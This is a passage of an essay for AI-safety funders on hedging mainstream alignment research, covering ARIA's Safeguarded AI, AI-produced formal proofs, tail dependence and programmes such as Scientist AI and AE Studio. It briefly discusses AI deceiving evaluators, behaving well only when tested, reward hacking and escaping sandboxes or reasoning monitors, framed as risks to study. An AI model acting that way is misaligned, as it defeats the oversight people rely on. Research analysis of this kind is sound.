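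Supporters of the scheme reply that many useful specifications are much narrower. Engineers already write them for aircraft controllers and medical devices. They can also define safety for a whole system even when they can't define it for each part. It is hard to say formally what counts as recognising a pedestrian, for instance, but fairly easy to say that a car must not hit one. For wider uses, Ammann suggests limiting how much an action may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for harm that would have happened anyway, but somebody still has to list the harmful outcomes.

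Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that most other approaches need some formal statement of what the AI should aim for, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. That is true of training on human feedback, for example. But if guaranteed safety and training on human feedback could both fail because nobody can define harm well enough, guaranteed safety offers less protection against that failure.

### What happened to ARIA's programme

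The largest attempt to put the scheme into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA launched in 2024. David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. It had three parts:

- Scaffolding: a mathematical language for world models and specifications, with software for writing and checking them.
- Machine learning: AI systems that could use this software to build models and find proofs.
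- Applications: trials in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

Together they would produce a gatekeeper and show that AI could be both useful and provably safe where mistakes have serious consequences. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, an announcement of the first funding call, compared the intended guarantees to those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. It noted that researchers had put very little effort into such guarantees because people considered them impossible or impractical.

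The programme began broadly as planned. ARIA paid for theoretical work at many universities and for Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research, which ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists as closed. In early 2025 it offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications by April that year.

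ARIA had also set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants.

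Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, the PIBBSS co-founder, took over as director. ARIA dropped the planned second phase of applications in the physical world, although it let existing projects finish. It had hoped to offer a much safer alternative to giving people general access to powerful models, but said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

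Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 moved the £18 million into tools. Ammann's second reason for the change was that international agreement to operate powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects sharing £22 million. They will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate group tries to break what they build. ARIA is accepting further proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the next deadline as 31 October 2026 and awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

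The main results so far are foundations and early models. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. ARIA's account of its progress includes no working gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI.

ARIA stopped before anyone had properly tried to build a gatekeeper, so the restructuring doesn't show that one is impossible. The money now pays for secure software, which would reduce the damage that criminals or hostile AI systems could do but would not by itself make a powerful AI safe to use. A funder who wants a hedge against the failure of mainstream alignment therefore can't assume that ARIA is already paying for one.

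The project on containing AI agents comes closest. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, has a fairly simple specification: nothing gets out except through approved channels. Engineers can check this without a model of biology or a definition of harm. If mainstream training failed and a model became hostile, a verified sandbox could still hold it, provided the hardware worked as the proof assumed. People would still have to decide which of the model's outputs were safe to use.

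### How much cheaper AI has made proofs

Cost used to be one of the most practical objections, because formal verification required rare specialists and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. HACMS, a US military research programme, showed that the results could be worth the cost. Ammann reports that its verified components withstood sustained attacks by security experts, including on a helicopter with people on board. But the method remained too expensive for most software.

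AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs, which a computer can check. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed each solution had cost less than $2,000 in computing but did not say how often it had spent that much and failed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's staff helped to put the proofs into Lean, so the $2,000 figure may also leave out some human labour.

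Two months later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reported that nearly all of them came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt.

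The release also shows why the checking matters. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI had warned that results without one could contain mistakes, and the day after publication it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A computer-checked proof is worth much more than one that merely looks convincing when AI can write mathematics faster than people can read it.

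Axiom Prover leads Lean's public leaderboard for difficult formal proofs, with 264 problems solved. The zlib project shows that general-purpose AI can also prove that real software has useful properties.

None of this shows what it would cost to verify a whole operating system, which is much larger than zlib, and ARIA's eight projects have yet to show how far the methods can be extended. Neural networks are even harder to verify. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, described extracting an addition algorithm from a trained network, rewriting it as ordinary code and proving that it could add any numbers. The speaker called this a toy example, and nobody knows whether a large language model contains algorithms that researchers could extract as cleanly.

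Researchers may be able to show that a neural network controlling a machine is safe without understanding the network. They can look for a certificate, a separate mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a function gives each state of a power grid a number, with low numbers for stable states and high numbers for dangerous ones. If the number never rises while the controller is running, a grid that starts in a stable state can't reach a dangerous one. An AI can search for such a function, and a small, trusted program can confirm that it has these properties. Ammann thinks this could work where a conventional proof would be hopeless. The confirmation still depends on the equations that describe the grid.

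Making proofs easier to produce answers only part of the objection about competitiveness. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this approach could not compete with generally capable AI. An assistant that may do only what a gatekeeper can prove safe will refuse many things that an unrestricted rival would attempt, however easy each proof is to produce. *Provably Safe AI* proposes to solve this by making it illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, much as governments forbid the sale of untested drugs. Even if the mathematics works, developers or governments might not accept such limits.

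### Why cheap proofs don't supply a correct world model

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. In pure mathematics the premises are definitions and axioms, so if the proof is sound, the only remaining question is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A person still has to read the statement to check this, but that can be far less work than reading the whole proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post from the software company noze, observes that someone who wants to check OpenAI's August results can read twelve formal statements instead of a 249-page manuscript.

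A further problem is that a world model's premises are claims about how people, machines and molecules behave. Deduction can't show that a model of the human immune system is complete. Researchers have to compare it with observations, and they can't observe situations that haven't happened yet. An AI may be very good at proposing models that fit existing data, but the gatekeeper will rely on them in new situations, perhaps ones the AI has created. Researchers would still have to assume that the model holds in untested situations, even though they would no longer have to assume this of the AI's behaviour.

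Dalrymple and colleagues discuss ways to reduce this problem, such as having AI write models in a form that experts can inspect, or keeping many candidate models and weighting them by how well they explain the evidence. More computing power improves the weighting, but it doesn't help if no candidate contains the crucial fact.

In the running example, mainstream research fails in 40% of cases. Suppose that in those cases a gatekeeper works only if proofs are practical to produce and there is an adequate world model with a matching specification. If the funder initially puts the chance of practical proofs at 20% and the chance of an adequate model and specification at 10%, the gatekeeper works in 2% of those cases and adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall chance of success. If AI raises the chance of practical proofs to 90%, the gatekeeper works in 9% of those cases and adds 3.6 points.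 Even if practical proofs were certain, it would add only 4 points, because the chance of an adequate model and specification would still be 10%.

These figures are invented and cover the whole approach, but a $10 million grant would change only part of it. If the money raised the chance of affordable proofs from 90% to 92%, it would add 0.08 points. If it raised the chance of an adequate model and specification from 10% to 12%, it would add 0.72 points, nine times as much and more than the 0.4 from the deception tests. AI companies are already paying for better provers. A funder who likes this hedge should probably look for people who can build world models and find flaws in them, and ask them to start with a system small enough that they could find out what they had missed.

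## Checking for assumptions shared with the mainstream

A programme that avoids one mainstream assumption may still depend on another. Guaranteed safe AI does not need good behaviour to carry over from tests to real use, and agent foundations might still apply if developers stopped building systems like today's. But if developers skipped every safety measure that slowed them down, they would also skip the gatekeeper that guaranteed safe AI relies on. The running example has so far ignored shared assumptions by giving the theory group the same 10% chance of delivering whether or not the mainstream succeeds.

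### Why a low correlation proves little

Correlation measures how two things vary together across all outcomes, but a hedge only has to work in the bad ones. Two investments could collapse together in a crisis and still have a low correlation because they are almost unrelated in ordinary years. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann argue in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) that risk managers therefore need to look beyond simple correlation, which is a natural measure for risks with normal or closely related distributions.

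The tendency of two bets to fail together in the worst cases is called tail dependence, and Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, compare ways of measuring it. For two results X and Y, where low values are bad, the coefficient of lower tail dependence is:

λ = lim P(Y ≤ y_u | X ≤ x_u) as u → 0

Here x_u is the level that X falls below with probability u, and y_u is the corresponding level for Y. If u is 5%, the expression gives the chance that Y has one of its worst 5% of results when X does. As u shrinks, these results become rarer and more extreme. A λ of 0.25 means about a quarter of the most extreme disasters for X are also disasters for Y.

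λ depends on the copula, the part of a statistical model that describes how two results vary together, separately from how each varies by itself. With a Gaussian copula, λ is zero at any correlation below 1. With a Student t copula with four degrees of freedom, which makes joint extremes fairly common, λ is about 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.08 even at a correlation of zero.

Tail dependence doesn't settle the matter either. According to *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification*, risks with tail dependence are not always harder to diversify than risks without it, at least under the measure European insurance rules use. An alignment funder would also struggle to estimate λ, because nobody has a record of past attempts to align powerful AI. In the running example, the mainstream either works or fails, so there are no increasingly extreme failures to examine.

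She can still ask how one bet does when the other has gone badly. For a hedge, this is the chance that it succeeds given that the mainstream has failed, which is already in the formula for marginal value.

### The running example with one shared assumption

Suppose the mainstream and the theory group both depend on researchers being right about what would make powerful AI dangerous, and the funder thinks there is a 70% chance they are. Both programmes fail if the researchers are wrong, and succeed or fail independently of each other if they are right. The programmes' stand-alone chances of success stay at 60% and 10%, since those figures already allow for the researchers being wrong.

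1. Each programme can succeed only when the assumption is true. In those cases the mainstream's chance is 60 ÷ 70, or 85.7%, and the theory group's is 10 ÷ 70, or 14.3%.
2. The chance that both succeed is 70% × 85.7% × 14.3%, or 8.6%.
3. The theory group succeeds 10% of the time, so it succeeds without the mainstream in 10 − 8.6, or 1.4% of cases.
4. The hedge therefore adds 1.4 points to the overall chance of success, which rises from 60% to 61.4%. Without the shared assumption, it added 4 points.
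5. The mainstream fails in 40% of cases, so the chance that the hedge delivers, given that failure, is 1.4 ÷ 40, or 3.6%.

In 30 of the mainstream's 40 points of failure, the shared assumption is false and the theory group can do nothing. In the other 10, the mainstream fails for reasons specific to it, and the group succeeds in 14.3% of those, which again gives 1.4 points.

For two events with probabilities m and h, the correlation is:

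r = (P(both) − m × h) ÷ √(m(1 − m) × h(1 − h))

With these figures, the correlation is (0.0857 − 0.06) ÷ √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.17. The hedge has lost nearly two-thirds of its value, even though many investors would be pleased with a correlation that low.

The correlation of 0.17 is misleading because a likely success and an unlikely one can never be closely correlated. Even if the theory group succeeded only when the mainstream did, which would make it useless as a hedge, the correlation would be just 0.27, so 0.17 is nearly two-thirds of the maximum.

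### Krakovna's axes of assumption

The funder can't observe that 70%, so she has to work out which assumptions the programmes share. She can start by placing research programmes along several axes, as Krakovna suggests in her 2017 essay for the Future of Life Institute.

- Similarity to current systems: researchers who expect future AI to work like today's can test safety on existing models. Others derive safety properties from first principles or look for designs that would be safer.
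- Level of abstraction: to teach an AI what people value, researchers could write down explicit ethical constraints, or they could look for a general procedure by which the AI would work out the values itself.
- Specified or learned goals: one paper tried to define an AI's impact on the world using about 20 billion variables. Another used human feedback to teach an AI complex tasks, such as a backflip, that are hard to specify directly.
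- Modularity: MIRI's theory concerns a single unified agent, while Eric Drexler has explored systems made of separately trained parts that can check one another.

Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Nobody knows which assumptions will turn out to be right, so a field that covers more of them is more likely to include research based on the right ones. The neglected assumptions she listed include modular systems, AI only moderately similar to today's, and less popular kinds of learning algorithm. She also wanted more abstract work on side effects and more practical work on reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well.

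Covering two positions on an axis can also provide a backup. In Krakovna's example, designers could tell an AI directly to keep the air breathable and also give it a general concept of harm that includes air pollution. If the general concept had a gap, the direct instruction might still prevent the damage.

The axes are good at showing where programmes differ but can miss what they have in common. Two programmes could be at opposite ends of all four axes and still both need developers to use their results. A position may also be empty because its assumption is implausible. Positions on the similarity axis change as AI changes. In 2017, Krakovna's example of a current system was an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards. Research on that kind of agent looks much less typical now that most work concerns language models.

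### Three smaller programmes

Besides agent foundations and guaranteed safe AI, the funder might consider three smaller programmes.

Steve Byrnes is preparing for AI that learns the way the human brain does. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he guesses that language models will stop improving before they become AGI, and expects someone to eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the brain's main learning algorithm. He hopes to find a reward function (the rule that determines what the system finds rewarding) that would give such an AI good motives, perhaps one modelled on human compassion and respect for norms.

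*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain the evidence, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system could also act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

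AE Studio is a software company that funds alignment research with income from its commercial work, according to 80,000 Hours' *AE Studio*. It gives engineers and computing power to ideas it thinks the rest of the field has overlooked. One of these is self-other overlap, which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope of making the model less likely to deceive people.

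### What each programme needs

The next table compares these programmes with the mainstream and the two larger hedges. "A correctly stated problem" means the researchers are right about what would make AI dangerous. "An agent with stable goals" means the dangerous AI pursues lasting goals of its own. "A usable world model" means an explicit model good enough to predict which actions would cause harm. The entries are judgements, based mostly on the stated aims of each programme's supporters.

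| Programme | Time | Adoption by developers | A correctly stated problem | An agent with stable goals | A usable world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Some, to correct each new model | Needed, and largely in place | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Agent foundations | Probably many years | Needed, perhaps for a new design | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Years, for a complicated setting | Needed, along with limits on what AI may do | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
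| Brain-like AGI safety | Must finish before such AI becomes powerful | Needed from whoever builds it | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Scientist AI | Less for a first guardrail, more for the full design | Needed, perhaps with government support | Needed | Not needed, but the predictor must have no goals | Needed |
| AE Studio | Some | Needed, but the methods may also improve the product | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

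Every programme needs something from each of the first three columns, so none of the hedges is fully independent of the mainstream. But two programmes that both need time may need very different amounts. If powerful AI arrived in two years, mainstream methods might be ready while the theory was unfinished. Only the hedge would fail in that case, and the funder should already have allowed for this in the 10%. Both fail for lack of time when AI improves so suddenly that mainstream researchers can't correct their mistakes and theorists can't finish their work.

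Byrnes's programme is especially exposed to this because he expects very fast progress once somebody understands the brain's algorithm. He imagines developers trying one obvious reward function after another and switching the system off whenever it misbehaves. He expects this process to eventually fail dangerously, and hopes the developers will then look for a better reward function in the published research. They can do so only if they notice the problem in time and a good one already exists. Byrnes says both of his current plans have severe problems that may not be solvable. For example, human social instincts may produce good behaviour only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power.

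His programme does protect against a change to a different kind of AI. He himself argues that safety researchers should prepare for different possible kinds of AGI because nobody knows which one will arrive. But the central claim of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces a revision of his introductory series, is that brain-like systems will have explicit reward functions and that the design of those functions will be critical for alignment. Most of this work would therefore not apply to a new kind of AI that had no such function.

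### Whether everyone has the same picture of the problem

The third column is the hardest to check because researchers who misunderstand a problem usually don't know it. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page in Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, counts 24 agendas that address the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify. These include the mainstream practice of writing rules for language models, as well as guaranteed safe AI and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. The list of problems comes from a 2023 post by David Dalrymple, who later designed ARIA's programme. Arb Research therefore uses one person's account of the dangers to classify both mainstream and minority work.

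Reviewers assigned these labels when sorting the field, and researchers might describe their own aims differently. Still, programmes with very different methods could easily share the same view of the problem. If that view were wrong, a better proof and a better training method might both solve the wrong problem.

Some groups in the catalogue do start from different assumptions. The Meaning Alignment Institute and others argue that many classical alignment problems come from a mistaken view of human values, which they think are hard to separate from the practices and institutions those values belong to. Other researchers think the main unit to align may be a market, a culture or a large group of interacting AI systems. On that view, every individual system could follow its instructions while the whole still caused a disaster. A funder worried mainly about the third column might learn more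 from these groups than from any hedge in the table, but she would still need a reason to think their alternative was right.

### Where the hedges differ

The mainstream can succeed without either of the assumptions in the last two columns. For example, if no usable world model existed, guaranteed safe AI would fail, but the mainstream might not. Depending on such an assumption lowers the hedge's stand-alone value but doesn't add a reason for it to fail alongside the mainstream.

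These columns matter more when the funder is choosing a second hedge. Agent foundations and Byrnes's programme both assume that the dangerous AI will be an agent with lasting goals. Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI both need a good model of the world, and Arb Research also lists LawZero, which Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, under guaranteed safe AI. If the funder already supports one programme in a pair, the other probably adds less than it would on its own. Choosing one programme from each pair would give the funder more varied hedges.

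Scientist AI also relies on an unusual assumption, that a system can become extremely good at prediction without acquiring goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. They would remove the goals and severely limit the ability to act. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to make such a predictor dangerous. Like a gatekeeper's proof, the argument depends on those conditions holding. Training would reward the system for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence and never for what happens after it answers, so it would have no incentive to manipulate people.

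Even a predictor without goals, such as Scientist AI, could help to create an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some aim and then carries out the answers. They propose having another copy of the system refuse dangerous questions, but they say that technical solutions alone can't deal with such risks and that laws and treaties are necessary. If governments and developers are unwilling to impose such limits, Scientist AI could fail for the same reason as a mainstream safeguard that companies chose not to use.

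A funder should separately check how closely a programme's system resembles today's systems, which Krakovna's first axis covers but the table does not. In the short term, LawZero's researchers plan to build a guardrail by further training an existing frontier model. Later, they want to train a new system from scratch, partly to avoid the habits that current models learn by imitating people. The short-term guardrail would probably share more failures with the mainstream, so a grant for it would fund a less independent hedge than the programme's name suggests.

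AE Studio overlaps with the mainstream more than the phrase "neglected approaches" might suggest. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that 15 people work on the programme, lists three outputs, two of which are papers on large language models, and says that the programme targets the average case of the alignment problem rather than the worst case. It also describes a search for "negative alignment taxes", methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Developers would have a commercial reason to adopt such methods, which helps with the second column. But if another technology replaced language models, or if a powerful model learned to behave well only when tested, AE Studio's methods could fail alongside more popular ones.

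### Many small bets with one assumption in common

AE Studio accepts that any single neglected idea will probably not turn out to be the decisive one, but argues that trying enough of them makes success far more likely. This is correct if their failures are mostly independent. For example, if the company tries 20 ideas, each with an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

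Now suppose that all 20 ideas need the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being true. If each idea still has a 2% chance overall, it must have a 10% chance when the assumption is true. The chance that at least one works is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 18%. The correlation between any two ideas is only 0.08, but the chance of finding a solution has fallen by almost half. More ideas would help very little, because the chance of success can never exceed 20%.

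Insurers have a similar problem. Cooke, Kousky and Joe warn that very small correlations between individual risks become much larger when many risks are added together, which undermines diversification. An alignment funder who supports 20 tiny projects could overlook the same effect if she looked only at how different each pair seemed.

### Shared funders, forums and evaluators

Programmes can also fail together because the same people fund and judge them. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's catalogue, which lists it as a funder of several of the agendas. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it also arranged the review of MIRI's papers that informed its grant to MIRI. This is not improper, but a mistake by one donor could affect which programmes survive and what other funders hear about them.

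If a donor like this withdrew, several hedges might lose their funding at once. The mainstream would suffer less because AI companies pay for much of it. Shared funding therefore makes the hedges more likely to fail together, but it doesn't by itself make them fail when the mainstream does. This matters less to a funder who supports just one hedge than to one who is counting on several.

The three smaller programmes get their money from fairly different sources. Byrnes has had support from Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute since August 2022, and AE Studio has its commercial income. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero began with $30 million from backers including familiar names in AI safety, such as the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from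 Canada and Germany* reports that it secured a further C$300 million from the two governments in September 2026. These programmes could probably continue if the usual donors lost interest.

Their ideas overlap more than their budgets do. Arb Research's entry on making reinforcement learning safer names Byrnes alongside Michael Cohen, one of Bengio's co-authors, and Joar Skalse, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. AE Studio's collaborators include researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research. Many researchers in both camps also publish on the same few forums. Newcomers may absorb a standard account of the problem from a training programme's reading list before they choose what to work on, much as shared reading gave Chen and colleagues' AI agents similar ideas.

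Contact between programmes also has benefits, since outsiders often find a programme's mistakes. Forum members are also far from unanimous. Byrnes writes that practically everyone working on the problem thinks many of the others' projects would make things worse if they succeeded. Nobody seems to have measured how much these social ties add to the risk of joint failure, so it is better to treat them as a reason to ask further questions than to deduct a fixed amount from a hedge's value.

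Evaluators are perhaps the easiest source of joint error for a funder to change. If she asks the same three advisers about every proposal, a blind spot in their view of alignment will affect her whole portfolio. She could replace one of them with somebody who rejects the usual account of the problem. Krakovna also mentions filtering proposals for quality and then choosing among the good ones by lottery. A lottery would stop the advisers' preferences from deciding between acceptable proposals, though the advisers would still decide which ones were acceptable.

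### Whether uncorrelated bets need different ways of knowing

Some people in the effective altruism movement, which has long helped fund AI safety, take this worry further. They argue that a portfolio is uncorrelated only if its researchers differ in their basic outlook and in what they count as knowledge.

1. People's outlook affects which solutions they notice. Someone who sees AI as a tool will look for ways to control it, while someone who thinks mainly about relationships may ask how an AI could come to care about people.
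2. Some useful knowledge comes only from taking part in a process, such as a long public discussion, so nobody can describe the result in advance.
3. Funders want applicants to say beforehand what they will produce and how to measure it.
4. Funders therefore keep choosing people who think alike, and the projects they choose may all miss the same thing.

The third step seems largely right, and the two-year frame in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues is one example. But research programmes that share a way of knowing need not fail together. Kitcher's chemists all belonged to the same science, and toy models could still succeed where crystallography failed. Agent foundations and guaranteed safe AI both rely on mathematics, but only guaranteed safe AI would fail for lack of a usable world model.

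A different way of knowing isn't enough to make a bet independent either. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. The model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias. Asking the public gives some protection if a company's staff choose bad principles. But Anthropic trained both models in much the same way, so both will fail if training on written principles doesn't carry over to new situations.

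The argument is strongest when applied to the third column of the table. If everybody in a field has misunderstood the problem in the same way, another expert from that field is unlikely to notice. This is a good reason to spend a little on people with a different background, even when their proposals are harder to assess. The funder can still ask them, as she would any applicant, why their work would succeed if mainstream research had failed for a particular reason. An applicant who can't answer may have an original project but hasn't yet shown that it is a hedge.

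### When an overlap is fatal

Since every programme in the table needs developers to use its results, a sceptic might conclude that none of them is really a hedge. But partial overlap lowers a hedge's value without removing it. Write m for the mainstream's stand-alone chance, h for the hedge's, and q for the chance that everything they both need is true. If they are otherwise independent, then:

marginal value = h × (1 − m ÷ q)

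The next table uses the running example's 60% and 10% and varies q.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Correlation | Added by the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 points |
| 90% | 0.05 | 3.3 points |
| 80% | 0.10 | 2.5 points |
| 70% | 0.17 | 1.4 points |
| 62.5% | 0.24 | 0.4 points |
| 60% | 0.27 | 0 points |

If q is 70%, the theory group still adds more than three times the 0.4 points that the deception tests add. The two add the same amount if q is 62.5%. If the programmes share several assumptions, q is the chance that all of them are true. Three independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have about a 73% chance of all being true, so the hedge is then worth 1.8 points.

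At 60%, the hedge becomes worthless, because the mainstream would then be certain to succeed whenever the shared assumption was true and could fail only in cases where the hedge fails too. Someone who thinks that mainstream methods will definitely work if developers use them, and that developers would treat the theory no differently, should not fund the theory group.

A shared assumption can also defeat the purpose of a grant. If the funder mainly fears deceptive AI, a guaranteed-safe scheme that relies on AI to write its specification and world model gives her little protection. She could ask the team to have people write both for a much smaller system, and compare the protection gained with the usefulness lost.

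Such changes can be worth paying for. In the running example, the theory group delivers in 14.3% of the cases where the shared assumption is true and in none of the others. If the group could do without that assumption and have a 14.3% chance in every case, it would add 40% × 14.3%, or 5.7 points, four times as much as before.

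## Judging whether a result would come in time and be used

Step 5 of the argument for hedging requires that a result reach AI developers in time and that they use it. The funder should have allowed for both in the theory group's 10%. But if she asked the theorists how likely they were to succeed, they probably told her how likely they were to finish the theory. They have no special knowledge of what a company would then do with it.

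### Developers may prefer easier methods

Kidd presented his PIBBSS grant partly as a hedge against alignment being harder than he expected. In the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a critic whom others called James doubted that the research would help even if alignment did prove harder.

James's argument depends on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He was unsure whether takeoff would be slow, but thought alignment would be much easier if it was. He said that all the prominent approaches therefore rely on a slow takeoff, and that people have mostly given up trying to find out which kind to expect. Even if theorists did plenty of good work, he suspected that developers would "just blast ahead with methods that are many times easier". Those methods would probably work in a slow takeoff, so nobody would need the theory, while in a fast one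 they would fail before anybody switched to the theory.

James allowed two exceptions but thought both unlikely. Researchers might learn to recognise a fast takeoff early enough, and with strong enough evidence, to make leading companies pause or abandon their plans. Or theorists might find a method so good that developers would choose it even in a slow takeoff. He added that the work could still be a good use of extra effort despite its low probability of success.

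His argument is strongest when mainstream methods fail because of a sudden jump in capability. Other failures would take longer. For instance, if developers gradually lose the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning, they may have several model generations to look for a replacement. They would still probably try familiar repairs first, such as a second monitor or another round of training, and turn to an unfamiliar theory only after those failed.

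Kidd replied that takeoff speed mattered less to his decision than how soon AGI would arrive and whether a sharp left turn would occur. He admitted that he didn't know which research would be most effective in a fast takeoff. He expected agent foundations to be most useful in two situations:

- AI progress stalls for a long time before AGI, which gives theorists time to work out how to design reliable agents.
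- Developers build AI systems that can do alignment research, a moratorium then stops anyone from building superintelligence, and the AI systems finish the theory during the moratorium. Existing theory helps the people supervising them to judge the results.

James called the need for human supervisors perhaps the most persuasive argument for agent foundations he knew, but he was unsure how much weight to give it. He wanted to know how much of the remaining work needs new concepts rather than applying existing ones, and how quickly people would lose the ability to supervise AI once it moved beyond the concepts they had developed. Somebody trained in today's theory could supervise much of the work if most of it applies existing concepts, but that training might help with only the first few steps if the work requires a long series of new ideas, each built on the last.

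### Waiting until the extra time exists

James also objected to paying for slow research before anybody knows there will be time for it. A moratorium would give researchers more time than they had expected, and they could start their long projects then. Until that happens, he argued, they should do work that would be useful sooner, because the decisive period seems close.

This would be good advice if trained theorists were available on the day a moratorium began. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd says that "Connectors", researchers who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research, often take years to develop. He thinks a training programme for them should ideally last 12 to 24 months, much longer than MATS, even with its optional four-month extension.

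These figures are the judgement of one person who runs such a programme, and pure theorists may need more or less time than Connectors. But if the figures are roughly right, a newcomer who started on the first day of a two-year moratorium would spend at least half of it in training. Altair estimates that a substantial body of results in his own field would take six years, which also makes a late start look unpromising.

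The funder can't solve this by saving her money for the moratorium, since money doesn't shorten theorists' training by much. She can, however, decide which work can wait. An experienced group could postpone a theorem that would take it six months to prove. But if the group broke up for lack of funding, its members might take other jobs, and replacing them could use up most of the extra time. James's objection therefore counts more against rushing any particular result than against training theorists and keeping them in the field.

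### Leaving the theory for AI to finish

There may never be a moratorium, but Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that slow research can be worth doing even if powerful AI arrives soon, because AI systems could take over where people stopped. On this view, an unfinished research programme is useful as instructions for those systems, so that people rely less on the AI's own judgement about which problems matter. The better people understand a line of research when the AI systems arrive, the better they can guide the work and choose between directions.

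Nesov thought this made it reasonable to prioritise work that people alone would need decades to make practical. He applied the argument especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and control are more likely to be useful soon.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that somebody has to decide to put the AI systems to work on the theory. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their automated workforce probably won't pursue it, and the earlier human effort will likely have been wasted. He concluded that theorists should give much more attention to their credibility and to a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He allowed that AI systems might recognise the value of an unpopular idea and persuade the company's leaders to try it.

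John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter much less. He argued that no company had a large or lasting lead, so as long as one of them kept selling access to a model near the frontier, researchers elsewhere could use it on whatever they liked, as they already did. They would mainly need the skill to use it well.

Lucas Teixeira, who was research director at PIBBSS when Kidd made his grant, objected that AI companies control most of the computing power and would keep a larger share of it for themselves once AI could automate research. Outside researchers could not keep up. Finishing the theory faster would not help if the arrival of dangerous AI sped up even more. Wentworth doubted that every company would stop selling access, or that a shortage of computing power would hold alignment research back at all.

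Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, suggested that companies might withdraw their best models from public use once those models became very useful for cyberattacks. He also pointed out that a 90-day lead matters much more when progress is fast.

Events since April 2025 have given both sides some support. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came from a model the public could not use. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports a common view among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic that the strongest models inside the two companies are now too dangerous to release. That makes Ruthenis's worry more plausible. But OpenAI's mathematical results took little computing power on average, so a small theory group might manage without a company's resources if it had access to a good enough model.

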